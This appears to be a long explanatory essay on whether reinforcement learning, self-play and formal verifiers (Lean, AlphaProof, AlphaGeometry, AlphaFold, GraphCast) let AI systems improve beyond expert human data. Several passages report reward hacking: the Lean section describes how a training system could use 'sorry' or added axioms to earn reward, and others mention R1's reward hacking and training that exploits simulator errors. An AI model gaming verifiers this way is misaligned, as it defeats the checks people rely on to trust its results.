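The starting model had already solved almost every problem that the trained model solved. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved all but one of those.

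A correct answer to a mathematics problem can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to problems it rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model solved 25 problems less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

They also ran RL themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, and tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 others as training went on:

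| RL steps | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

This looks like the imaginary test above, though the losses are smaller. It is less certain that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve than that it fails to widen it. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same problems, the models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, and on an easier test all six did. The differences were about a point in either direction, while the gains on a single attempt were at least 14 points.

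Yue and colleagues think the starting point explains the result. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and could discover any strategy by chance. A language model's attempts nearly all follow patterns from human text, and those that stray far from them are usually nonsense and get no reward. Human text therefore makes RL possible, because it lets some attempts succeed, but it also limits RL, which can only reinforce what the model tries.

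Copying a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. Worked solutions from a better solver can therefore add something that RL did not add at this scale. Here the better solver was a much larger model that had itself learned through RL.

### Getting the same gains without training

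If RL mostly makes good answers more frequent, choosing more carefully among a base model's answers should give similar gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling complete answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which makes likely answers much more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

Favouring the most likely whole solutions differs from sampling at low temperature, which favours the most likely next token. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. Low temperature favours the second opening because its total probability is 0.6, whereas comparing whole solutions favours the first because its solution is the most likely.

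No one can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program revises drafts instead. It writes a block of text, picks a random point in the draft, and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It keeps the new version if the model assigns it a higher probability, and sometimes even if not, without using any information about whether the answer is correct. After ten such revisions, it adds the next block.

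| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one answer per problem (%) | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Whole-answer sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Karan and Du's sampling method came close to RL on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the RL run had not trained on. Low temperature alone produced most of the gain, so part of what RL seems to add can be had by lowering the temperature. The sampling method uses about nine times as many tokens per answer, whereas RL needs extra computation only during training. The method's largest margin over RL, 60 points on HumanEval with a different model, is weak evidence for sampling because RL had made that model worse at programming.

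In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it got 23.5% right on the first try and solved all 29 within 64 tries, so it could already solve these problems some of the time before RL.

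Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine what RL had changed. This tool splits a network's internal activity into thousands of patterns that people can try to interpret. The patterns that RL strengthened most involved arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Adding these patterns to another model of the same size that had not been trained with RL raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that RL had achieved. But these scores counted an answer only if the model put it inside a required wrapper. When the grader ignored the wrapper, the base model scored 27.5% and the RL-trained model scored 30.8%. This short RL run had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the format the grader required.

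The 29 problems are also easy. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL-trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the base model's score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. So prompting achieved nearly all of RL's gain on the easy problems but much less of it on the hard ones.

### When RL reaches further

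All these results come from fairly short training. The runs in Yue and colleagues' table stop at 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL at a much larger scale would overtake the base model. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper that Du and colleagues cite, reports that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Du and colleagues' experiment with longer training is weaker evidence. After 2,000 more steps, the model scored 40.8% with the wrapper ignored, against 30.0% for the base model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. But they measured it on single attempts, so it could also be sharpening. The error ranges they give for a related test imply that it had only about 120 problems, and a gain of 13 problems out of 120 could be partly luck.

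Nobody knows exactly what text a commercial base model was trained on, so a controlled experiment can give better evidence. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built their own training text from computer-generated word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on each other, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. Because a program can check every step, the researchers counted a solution as right only if all the steps and the final answer were correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

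One study trained a model of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty. It measured how often the resulting models solved a problem in a single attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts (pass@128). On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the single-attempt score but never improved pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On problems of 11 to 20 operations, RL did improve pass@128, by up to 42 points, when it trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, slightly harder than those the base model was trained on. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too far beyond the base model's range.

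Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps got different results because their problems differed in how hard they were for the base model. Studies that found only sharpening had tested ordinary mathematics and code, which are so common on the web that the base model could already solve most problems if it had enough tries. The studies that found real gains mostly used artificial tasks that rarely appear in human text. The resulting advice is to train on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. Explorer-Zero similarly rewards its proposer most for tasks that the solver completes half the time.

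This explains a lot, but probably not everything. Yue and colleagues' base model failed to solve 31% of the olympiad-style problems in 256 attempts, so RL could have added many newly solved problems, but it didn't. Perhaps too few of the practice problems were at the right difficulty. Nobody has rerun the experiment with problems selected for difficulty.

In a second experiment, which bears more directly on expert text, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the base model's training text consisted of problems from an unfamiliar setting, using only the simplest ones. When these problems made up 0.1% of the text or less, RL could not teach the model to reason in that setting, but at 1% it could, even on problems of 20 operations. If this holds for real models, the training text needs to cover a field but doesn't need to include its hardest work.

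The model also did better when it learned to predict worked solutions before RL. These were solutions to problems like those it would later practise on, and they raised its score on the hardest problems by 10.8 points over RL alone, for the same amount of computing. A program wrote the solutions, so the result is evidence that worked solutions help, but not that people must write them.

Most of the models in this dispute are far smaller than DeepSeek's base model, which has 671 billion parameters. Du and colleagues' had 1.5 to 7 billion, Karan and Du's main ones had 7 billion, and Zhang and colleagues' had 100 million. Small models also gained little from RL in some of DeepSeek's early trials, so results from small models may understate what RL can do. But a larger base model can already produce more solutions, which leaves more for RL to sharpen.

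### How much one reward can teach

There is also an argument that verifiable-reward training must be wasteful. A right-or-wrong reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. For a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Checking whether an answer is correct gives an average of 1 bit of information when the model's success rate is 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and about 0.01 bits at 0.1%. When failure is nearly certain, the model learns almost nothing from another failure. A worked solution gives it something to learn at every token. If each token of a 500-token solution is as uncertain to the model as a coin toss, the solution carries 500 bits.

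R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most 5.3 million bits of information about whether its answers were correct. That is around 660 kilobytes, about the size of the text of one long novel. Collecting it took 512 chips more than a week.

A reward carries less information than a worked solution, but it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and much of the information in a worked solution concerns wording. Picking the best of 64 approaches that a model already has takes only 6 bits. Training a model to favor its better approaches therefore takes little information, which fits the evidence that reinforcement learning does this well. Finding a long argument that the model almost never produces takes many attempts, because the model gets no reward until it happens to produce one that succeeds. Even so, the computing for R1-Zero cost far less than expert grading of the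 same attempts would have.

The number of rewards doesn't limit how much skill a system can gain either. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman in its first 4.9 million games, whose results gave it at most 4.9 million bits, slightly less than R1-Zero got. It could do this because its search also supplied a training target for every move. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the short program that trained AlphaZero in principle already contains everything it produced, but the trained network is vastly larger because it stores the results of a long computation.

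Rewards can also give more information than whether the final answer is correct. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct steps as well as the final answer, their model did less reward hacking and reasoned more accurately. They could do this because a program had every step in advance. DeepSeek gave up on scoring steps in ordinary mathematics.

### Starting with no human text

All the methods discussed so far start with a base model trained on trillions of words written by people. Silver's company wants to train models without that text. Cowsik and colleagues have run the most direct test of this idea yet, although at a tiny scale.

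They start with two randomly initialized networks, a *generator* and a *learner*, and repeat the following round:

1. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts. The program `+[.++]`, for example, sets a number to 1, then keeps printing it and adding 2.
2. A computer runs each program and records its output as a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), here 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.
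3. The learner trains to predict each next byte, exactly as a language model trains to predict the next token.
4. The generator receives a reward for programs whose output is useful to the learner, and RL makes such programs more likely.

The hard part is defining "useful". A reward for difficulty would fail, because the generator could earn it by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues used

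$$r_i = \Big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\ P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|$$

Here $\theta_e$ stands for the learner's parameters in round $e$, and $\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}$ for those halfway through the training so far. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ measures how each parameter affects the learner's error on output $y_i$, and $P_e$ rescales the parameters by the size of their usual updates. The reward is large when learning from $y_i$ would move the parameters along the line they were already moving on. An output the learner has mastered gives almost no gradient, and a random one gives a gradient in an unrelated direction, so both get little reward.

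The generator found programs for Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within 512 rounds. The researchers found no program for any of these sequences among 164 million written at random. The learner also picked up some general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list almost perfectly, without further training.

They then tested the learner on human data it had never trained on, including web text, images, speech and DNA. They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each next byte using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and uniform guessing scores 8. On web text, a group of four learners with 1 million parameters each scored 5.34, which amounts to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 256 for uniform guessing. A program using only the frequency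 of each character in English would score roughly 4.5, so these small learners had not learned even the letter frequencies of English.

Larger models and longer training steadily improved the predictions. But the fitted curve for text implies that halving the remaining gap to the curve's floor takes about 280 times as much compute. The largest models had under 25 million parameters. A generator that people had designed to resemble the structure of language, using random grammars, gave better results than self-play on text and code but worse results on images, music and speech.

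The "zero data" in the title refers to training. The researchers used prediction scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so some information about human text still influenced the model through those settings.

Cowsik and colleagues don't see the method as a replacement for human data. They distinguish structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about one particular world. Self-play can discover the shared structure, but computation alone can't reveal which sounds English speakers use for "dog", or that a tight chest can mean a heart attack. A system has to get such facts from people or from the world.

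Self-play may be more useful as a supplement to human data. When Cowsik and colleagues then trained a self-play model on real recordings, it converged after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random parameters, but the two ended up close in quality. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis, Yang (2026) starts with a fixed amount of human text and has the model write additional training text for itself, without help from a finished assistant.

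## Formal mathematics: software checks every proof

Checking whether a theorem follows from its assumptions requires no further facts from people or the world. Mathematics is therefore the most natural field outside games for a system that learns from its own attempts, if something can check them. R1-Zero's verifiers checked only final answers in mathematics, whereas a *proof assistant* checks every step of an argument written as code.

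### A theorem and its proof in Lean

Most recent AI work on formal proofs uses a proof assistant called Lean. This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two propositions P and Q, if "P and Q" holds, then "Q and P" holds. In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair made of a proof of P and a proof of Q. The second line proves the statement with a function that takes such a pair, names its parts `hp` and `hq`, and returns them in the opposite order as a proof of "Q and P". If the line ended in `⟨hp, hq⟩`, Lean would report an error, because the first place needs a proof of Q and `hp` is a proof of P.

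People rarely write proofs in this form. They write *tactics*, short commands that build the function for them. For this theorem, `intro P Q h; simp [h]` is enough. Some tactics are large programs that may contain bugs, but this matters little because a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks whether every finished proof fits its statement. Only the kernel has to be correct, so a person or an AI system can find a proof by any method, including guessing.

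Lean has two loopholes that a system in training could use to earn its reward. It could write `sorry` in place of a missing step, or declare an *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. DeepMind's researchers therefore used the standard version of Lean to recheck every proof that their program AlphaProof found, and confirmed that each relied only on Lean's three usual axioms.

With those loopholes closed, Lean is about as good a verifier as the rules of Go. It meets most of Wei's conditions, since it gives the same verdict to everyone, usually within seconds or minutes, and can check many proofs at once. It also needs no answer key, so it can check a proof of something that nobody has proved before. (Proof assistants can also show that a program meets a written specification, as researchers have done for a C compiler.)

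### AlphaGeometry's invented theorems

Very few human proofs exist in a form a computer can check, and olympiad geometry has hardly any. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, avoided the shortage by having a program generate its own theorems. Their system, AlphaGeometry, uses a small language made for plane geometry instead of Lean.

The program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises from simple constructions, such as taking a midpoint or a centroid. A deduction engine then derived everything it could from each set by applying geometric rules of the form "if X then Y" and solving equations relating angles, ratios and distances. For each conclusion, the program traced its proof back to the premises used.

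Some proofs needed a point that does not appear in the conclusion. For instance, adding D, the midpoint of BC, helps to show that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The program moved such extra points from the premises into the proof, so that each became an example of where to add a point. After removing duplicates, it had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which included an extra point.

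Trinh and colleagues trained a language model with 151 million parameters on these proofs alone, without any human text. On a new problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If it gets stuck, the model suggests a point and the engine tries again, repeating until they find a proof or reach a limit. The researchers tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

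| Method | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique (previous best) | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with points that GPT-4 suggested | 15 |
| Engine, with points from human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The last two rows compare expert knowledge with self-made data on the same subtask. When OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, for example, one of the 18 rules of thumb adds a point C so that O is the midpoint of AC. Together, the rules added four solutions to the engine's 14, while the trained model added 11, for a total of 25. With a fifth of its training data, AlphaGeometry still solved 21.

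AlphaGeometry avoided the need for human-written solutions without using reinforcement learning. Its model imitated worked solutions, as InstructGPT did, but a program wrote them. This works only where an engine can derive a great deal on its own, and Trinh and colleagues say that building such engines for other fields takes deep expertise. Even in geometry, their formal language could express only 75% of the IMO problems they considered, leaving out types such as geometric inequalities.

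### AlphaProof

AlphaProof works in Lean on problems in algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues based it on AlphaZero (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025), so one network suggests moves and estimates the value of positions to guide a tree search. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. For example, in a proof that there is always a prime number larger than $n$, a good move is to define $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$.

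AlphaZero started from random parameters, but the network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean. Each step pairs a position in the proof with the tactic the human author chose, so these steps are expert human data.

Unlike a Go program, which can start every game from an empty board, a prover needs a large stock of statements to prove, and people have translated few into Lean. DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to do the translation. Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50. The model then practised on problems that already had a trusted translation, and AlphaProof checked each attempt by trying to prove it equivalent to the trusted version. The model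 turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements by writing many versions of each. This took around 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), more than the 80,000 that AlphaProof's main RL run took.

On its first try, the translator got 60% of 50 IMO problems right, but only a third of the combinatorics problems among them. Its errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that a prover can practise on, and AlphaProof was told at random to prove or disprove each statement.

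In the RL stage, each tactic costs −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of steps still needed. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the value is that of the longest part. If the parts need 3 and 5 more steps, it is −5 and not −8, which encourages splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The search turns a move's value $V$ into a score

$$Q = \gamma^{-V-1}$$

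where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a tactic that completes the proof scores 1, and one that is the first of five remaining steps scores 0.66. The search adds an exploration bonus like AlphaGo Zero's. Among several unproved parts it favours the hardest, because an easy part is worthless if the hard one can't be proved.

AlphaProof discarded failed proofs and learned nothing from them. A scheduler therefore favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. It also allowed longer searches after failures. Throughout this stage, one in ten training examples still came from the human proofs in Mathlib.

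When AlphaProof's ordinary search can't solve a problem, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of it, such as simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. A copy of AlphaProof then runs the whole RL loop on the variants and the original together. The easier variants give it successes to learn from, which the original alone would not.

| Computing per problem | High-school contests (%) | Past IMO problems (%) | Putnam, for undergraduates (%) |
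|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The previous best system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. The extra training took 500 TPU-days per problem, or about 129,000 TPU-days for the 258 IMO problems, more than the main RL run. Results in combinatorics remained weak, with 20.3% of problems solved, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

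At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

That result also depended on human experts, who translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Their first day of attempts to translate one combinatorics problem failed. Several problems also asked contestants to find an answer and then prove it, and Gemini, an ordinary language model trained on human text, guessed the answers. It proposed 500 for each of these problems. AlphaProof quickly disproved at least 98% of the wrong ones on two problems, but only 7% on the hardest.

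| Input from people | AlphaGeometry | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| General text | none | 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics |
| Expert traces | none | 300,000 proof steps, and about 2,500 translated problems |
| Expert judgments | none in training | Lean experts compared versions of the translator |
| Problems | none | about 1 million |
| Verifier | deduction rules and a list of constructions | Lean, Mathlib's definitions and about 100 added theorems |

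AlphaGeometry relies on people almost as little as AlphaZero does, but it works in a field nearly as closed as a board game. AlphaProof covers much more mathematics and used human material of almost every kind. It always had human proofs to learn from, so its results can't show whether it needed them. Learning from them took only about 10 TPU-days and let it skip the period in which nearly every attempt would have been invalid.

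### From competitions to open problems

Competition problems no longer separate the best provers. In the 2025 Putnam contest, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). AxiomProver and Harmonic's Aristotle have also written Lean proofs for open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts still steer some of the longer projects. Two experts worked with Numina's system to formalize the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and one mathematician guided another project for ten days.

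OpenAI has made the largest claims about open problems. On September 8, 2026, it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI concluded that solutions can break down. The company said it took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

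On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published the results it judged significant, so the ratio of 372 to 4,000 is not a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

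OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland worries about the rest. He expects most to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

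Mathematicians have confirmed much less than OpenAI has claimed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. Infobae's late-November account gives individual mathematicians' impressions but no count of confirmed results. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

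Three weeks later OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with the 1,147-page proof. The committee told the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*) that before any release of the proof, it "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

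These results are poor evidence on whether models need expert data. They show that a model can produce new mathematics that passes a formal check, but OpenAI hasn't named the October model or released its prompts. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the allegation is true, the Navier–Stokes result relied substantially on experts' unpublished work, and Lean's check of the proof would not reveal that.

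### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, which a kernel can't check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems whose solutions are hard to judge without expert review. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao described the same difficulty in training on olympiad proofs. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. The next month OpenAI reported that an experimental model had written such proofs for five of the six IMO problems and that three former medallists had graded them. OpenAI didn't explain how it had scored the far larger number of attempts in training.

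In November 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write proofs with a language model as the grader. The grader was first trained on proofs that experts had scored as sound, slightly flawed or wrong, and it learned to match the scores and list the errors. It could reach the right score while listing errors that didn't exist, so another model checked whether the errors were real. The grader then supplied the reward for training a prover, which also earned reward for assessing its own proofs accurately. DeepSeek reported a gold-medal-level score on the 2025 IMO problems and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam.

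This greatly reduces the expert judgment needed per proof but doesn't remove it, because the grader learned what a sound proof is from experts' scores. It also gives up Lean's guarantee, so the prover could learn the kind of reward hacking DeepSeek had already seen with R1.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Lean can check that an argument proves its statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the rule $a - b + b = a$, which looks obvious on paper, fails when $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Translating a problem into Lean can also introduce contradictory conditions, such as $n > 5$ and $n < 2$. No number meets both, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Hubert and colleagues had to correct statements in a published collection of test problems because some had contradictory conditions and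 others were false.

AlphaGeometry's test set includes a subtler case, the first problem of the 2004 IMO, which requires a proof that a certain point lies between B and C. The translated version required only a proof that the point was on the line through B and C, which extends beyond both points. AlphaGeometry proved that and found that one of the premises was unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues present this as the discovery of a more general theorem, but note that the proof doesn't guarantee that the point lies between B and C.

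The Navier–Stokes proof went wrong elsewhere, in the translation between the Lean code and the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's paper with its code and finds, for example, that an estimate in the paper is stronger than anything the code proves. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. So mathematicians who study the paper to learn how the solution works may be reading an argument that no software has checked.

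Checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof, because a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands, but it requires someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics. DeepMind's translator got 40% of IMO problems wrong. A system can still train on the mistranslated problems, but a verified proof of one would not establish that the original theorem is true.

People also decide which concepts Mathlib contains. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, the library lacked basic notions of olympiad geometry such as incircles, so the researchers couldn't state many of the problems. Hubert and colleagues say that moving from solving problems to building theories, which requires continually adding new concepts, is a particular challenge for this approach. A checker can reject a badly formed definition, but it doesn't test whether a definition is useful.

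Most of AlphaGeometry's 100 million theorems are correct but of no interest to anyone, and AlphaProof's scheduler counted a problem as "interesting" if AlphaProof solved it only some of the time. Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste as an open research question. Judging whether a result is new also takes human knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by its model Astra with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) noted that they contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Experts nevertheless told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

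Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's October model poses its own problems, because a few of its questions are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the mathematicians doubt anyone at the company thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

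## Natural science: experiments and simulators as the check

Lean can check a proof, but whether a claim about a protein or a storm is correct depends on how the protein or storm behaves. A developer can check such a claim by comparing it with existing measurements, running a simulation, or doing a new experiment. The figures below are rough and come from one typical example of each method.

| Source of truth | Cost of one check | Time | Typical error |
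|---|---|---|---|
| Stored measurement (a protein's shape) | almost nothing, after about $100,000 for the original measurement | under a second | 0.6 Å between two crystal structures of the same protein |
| Simulator (the energy of a crystal) | up to a few dollars of computing | minutes to hours | about 0.1 eV per atom |
| New experiment (a reaction in an automated laboratory) | from around a dollar of chemicals upwards | hours to days | varies with the instrument and with whoever interprets the result |

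An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å across. An electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy, and a difference of a few hundredths of an eV per atom can determine whether a crystal is stable or breaks down into other compounds.

### Measurements that scientists have already made

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a 2020 contest on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method.

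The main quantity that training reduced was, in simplified form,

$$\frac{1}{10}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{i,j}\ \min\Big(10,\ \big\lVert T_i^{-1}x_j-\hat T_i^{-1}\hat x_j\big\rVert\Big)$$

where $x_j$ is the measured position of atom $j$, $T_i$ is the measured position and orientation of amino acid $i$, and a hat marks AlphaFold's prediction. The formula takes the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn and measures how far every atom is from where it should be. Distances above 10 Å count as 10, so one badly misplaced end of the chain doesn't dominate.

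This formula uses no biologist's reasoning about folding, but every $x_j$ came from an experiment. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive started in 1971, held about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold won the contest. The archive's American branch estimates that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000, so replacing them all would cost about $17 billion.

An archived protein structure resembles expert human data because an expert produced it, but the molecule determines what it contains. A system that imitates such measurements can therefore surpass the people who made them. The biologist Andrei Lupas used an AlphaFold prediction to solve in about half an hour a structure that his group had failed to solve for a decade. Silver and Sutton's ceiling on imitation applies to records of what people do, but much scientific data consists of measurements of nature.

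AlphaFold also learned from its own output. The researchers had it predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences without known structures, kept the confident predictions, and used them as three quarters of the examples for training a new copy. This improved accuracy, but the predictions were worth learning from only because an earlier copy had learned from the archive of known structures.

Measurements also set the standard for judging predictions. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) found that AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from crystal structures by 1.0 Å, while structures from two crystals of the same protein typically differed by 0.6 Å.

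Weather forecasting has a similar archive. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, which uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours ahead. The model feeds its predictions back in as input to produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. It beat the main forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures.

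GraphCast learned from 39 years of *reanalysis*, not from forecasters' work. In reanalysis, ECMWF combines past observations with a physics model to estimate the weather everywhere on the globe, including places without instruments. By 2018 it used about 24 million observations a day. The training data therefore includes meteorologists' physics and its errors. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their main comparison because the reanalysis has known biases in rainfall.

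Training GraphCast to minimize squared error also makes its longer forecasts blurry. If a storm is equally likely to drop 10 mm of rain on one town or on its neighbour, the forecast that minimizes squared error is 5 mm for both, even though only one of them will get rain. GraphCast's forecasts still start from ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, so the network replaced the forecasting model but not the observations.

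### Simulators and the errors that training finds

Existing records don't cover situations that have never arisen. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, for nuclear fusion research. The one in Lausanne, Switzerland, holds a plasma for a few seconds, then needs about 15 minutes to cool, and a controller that is still learning to operate the coils could damage it. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) therefore trained the controller in a simulator in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*.

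The controller is a neural network that reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The physicists specified the plasma's shape, position and current, and the reward measured how close the simulated plasma came to those targets. They gave no examples of how to operate the coils. When they ran the network on the real machine without further training, it kept the plasma's shape within 0.78 cm of the target and its current within 0.6%. Another network held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

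This is RL without expert traces, and it worked on hardware. The main danger is that training exploits the simulator's mistakes. If $r(x)$ is the true quality of a control strategy $x$ and $e(x)$ is the simulator's error, training maximizes

$$\hat r(x) = r(x)+e(x)$$

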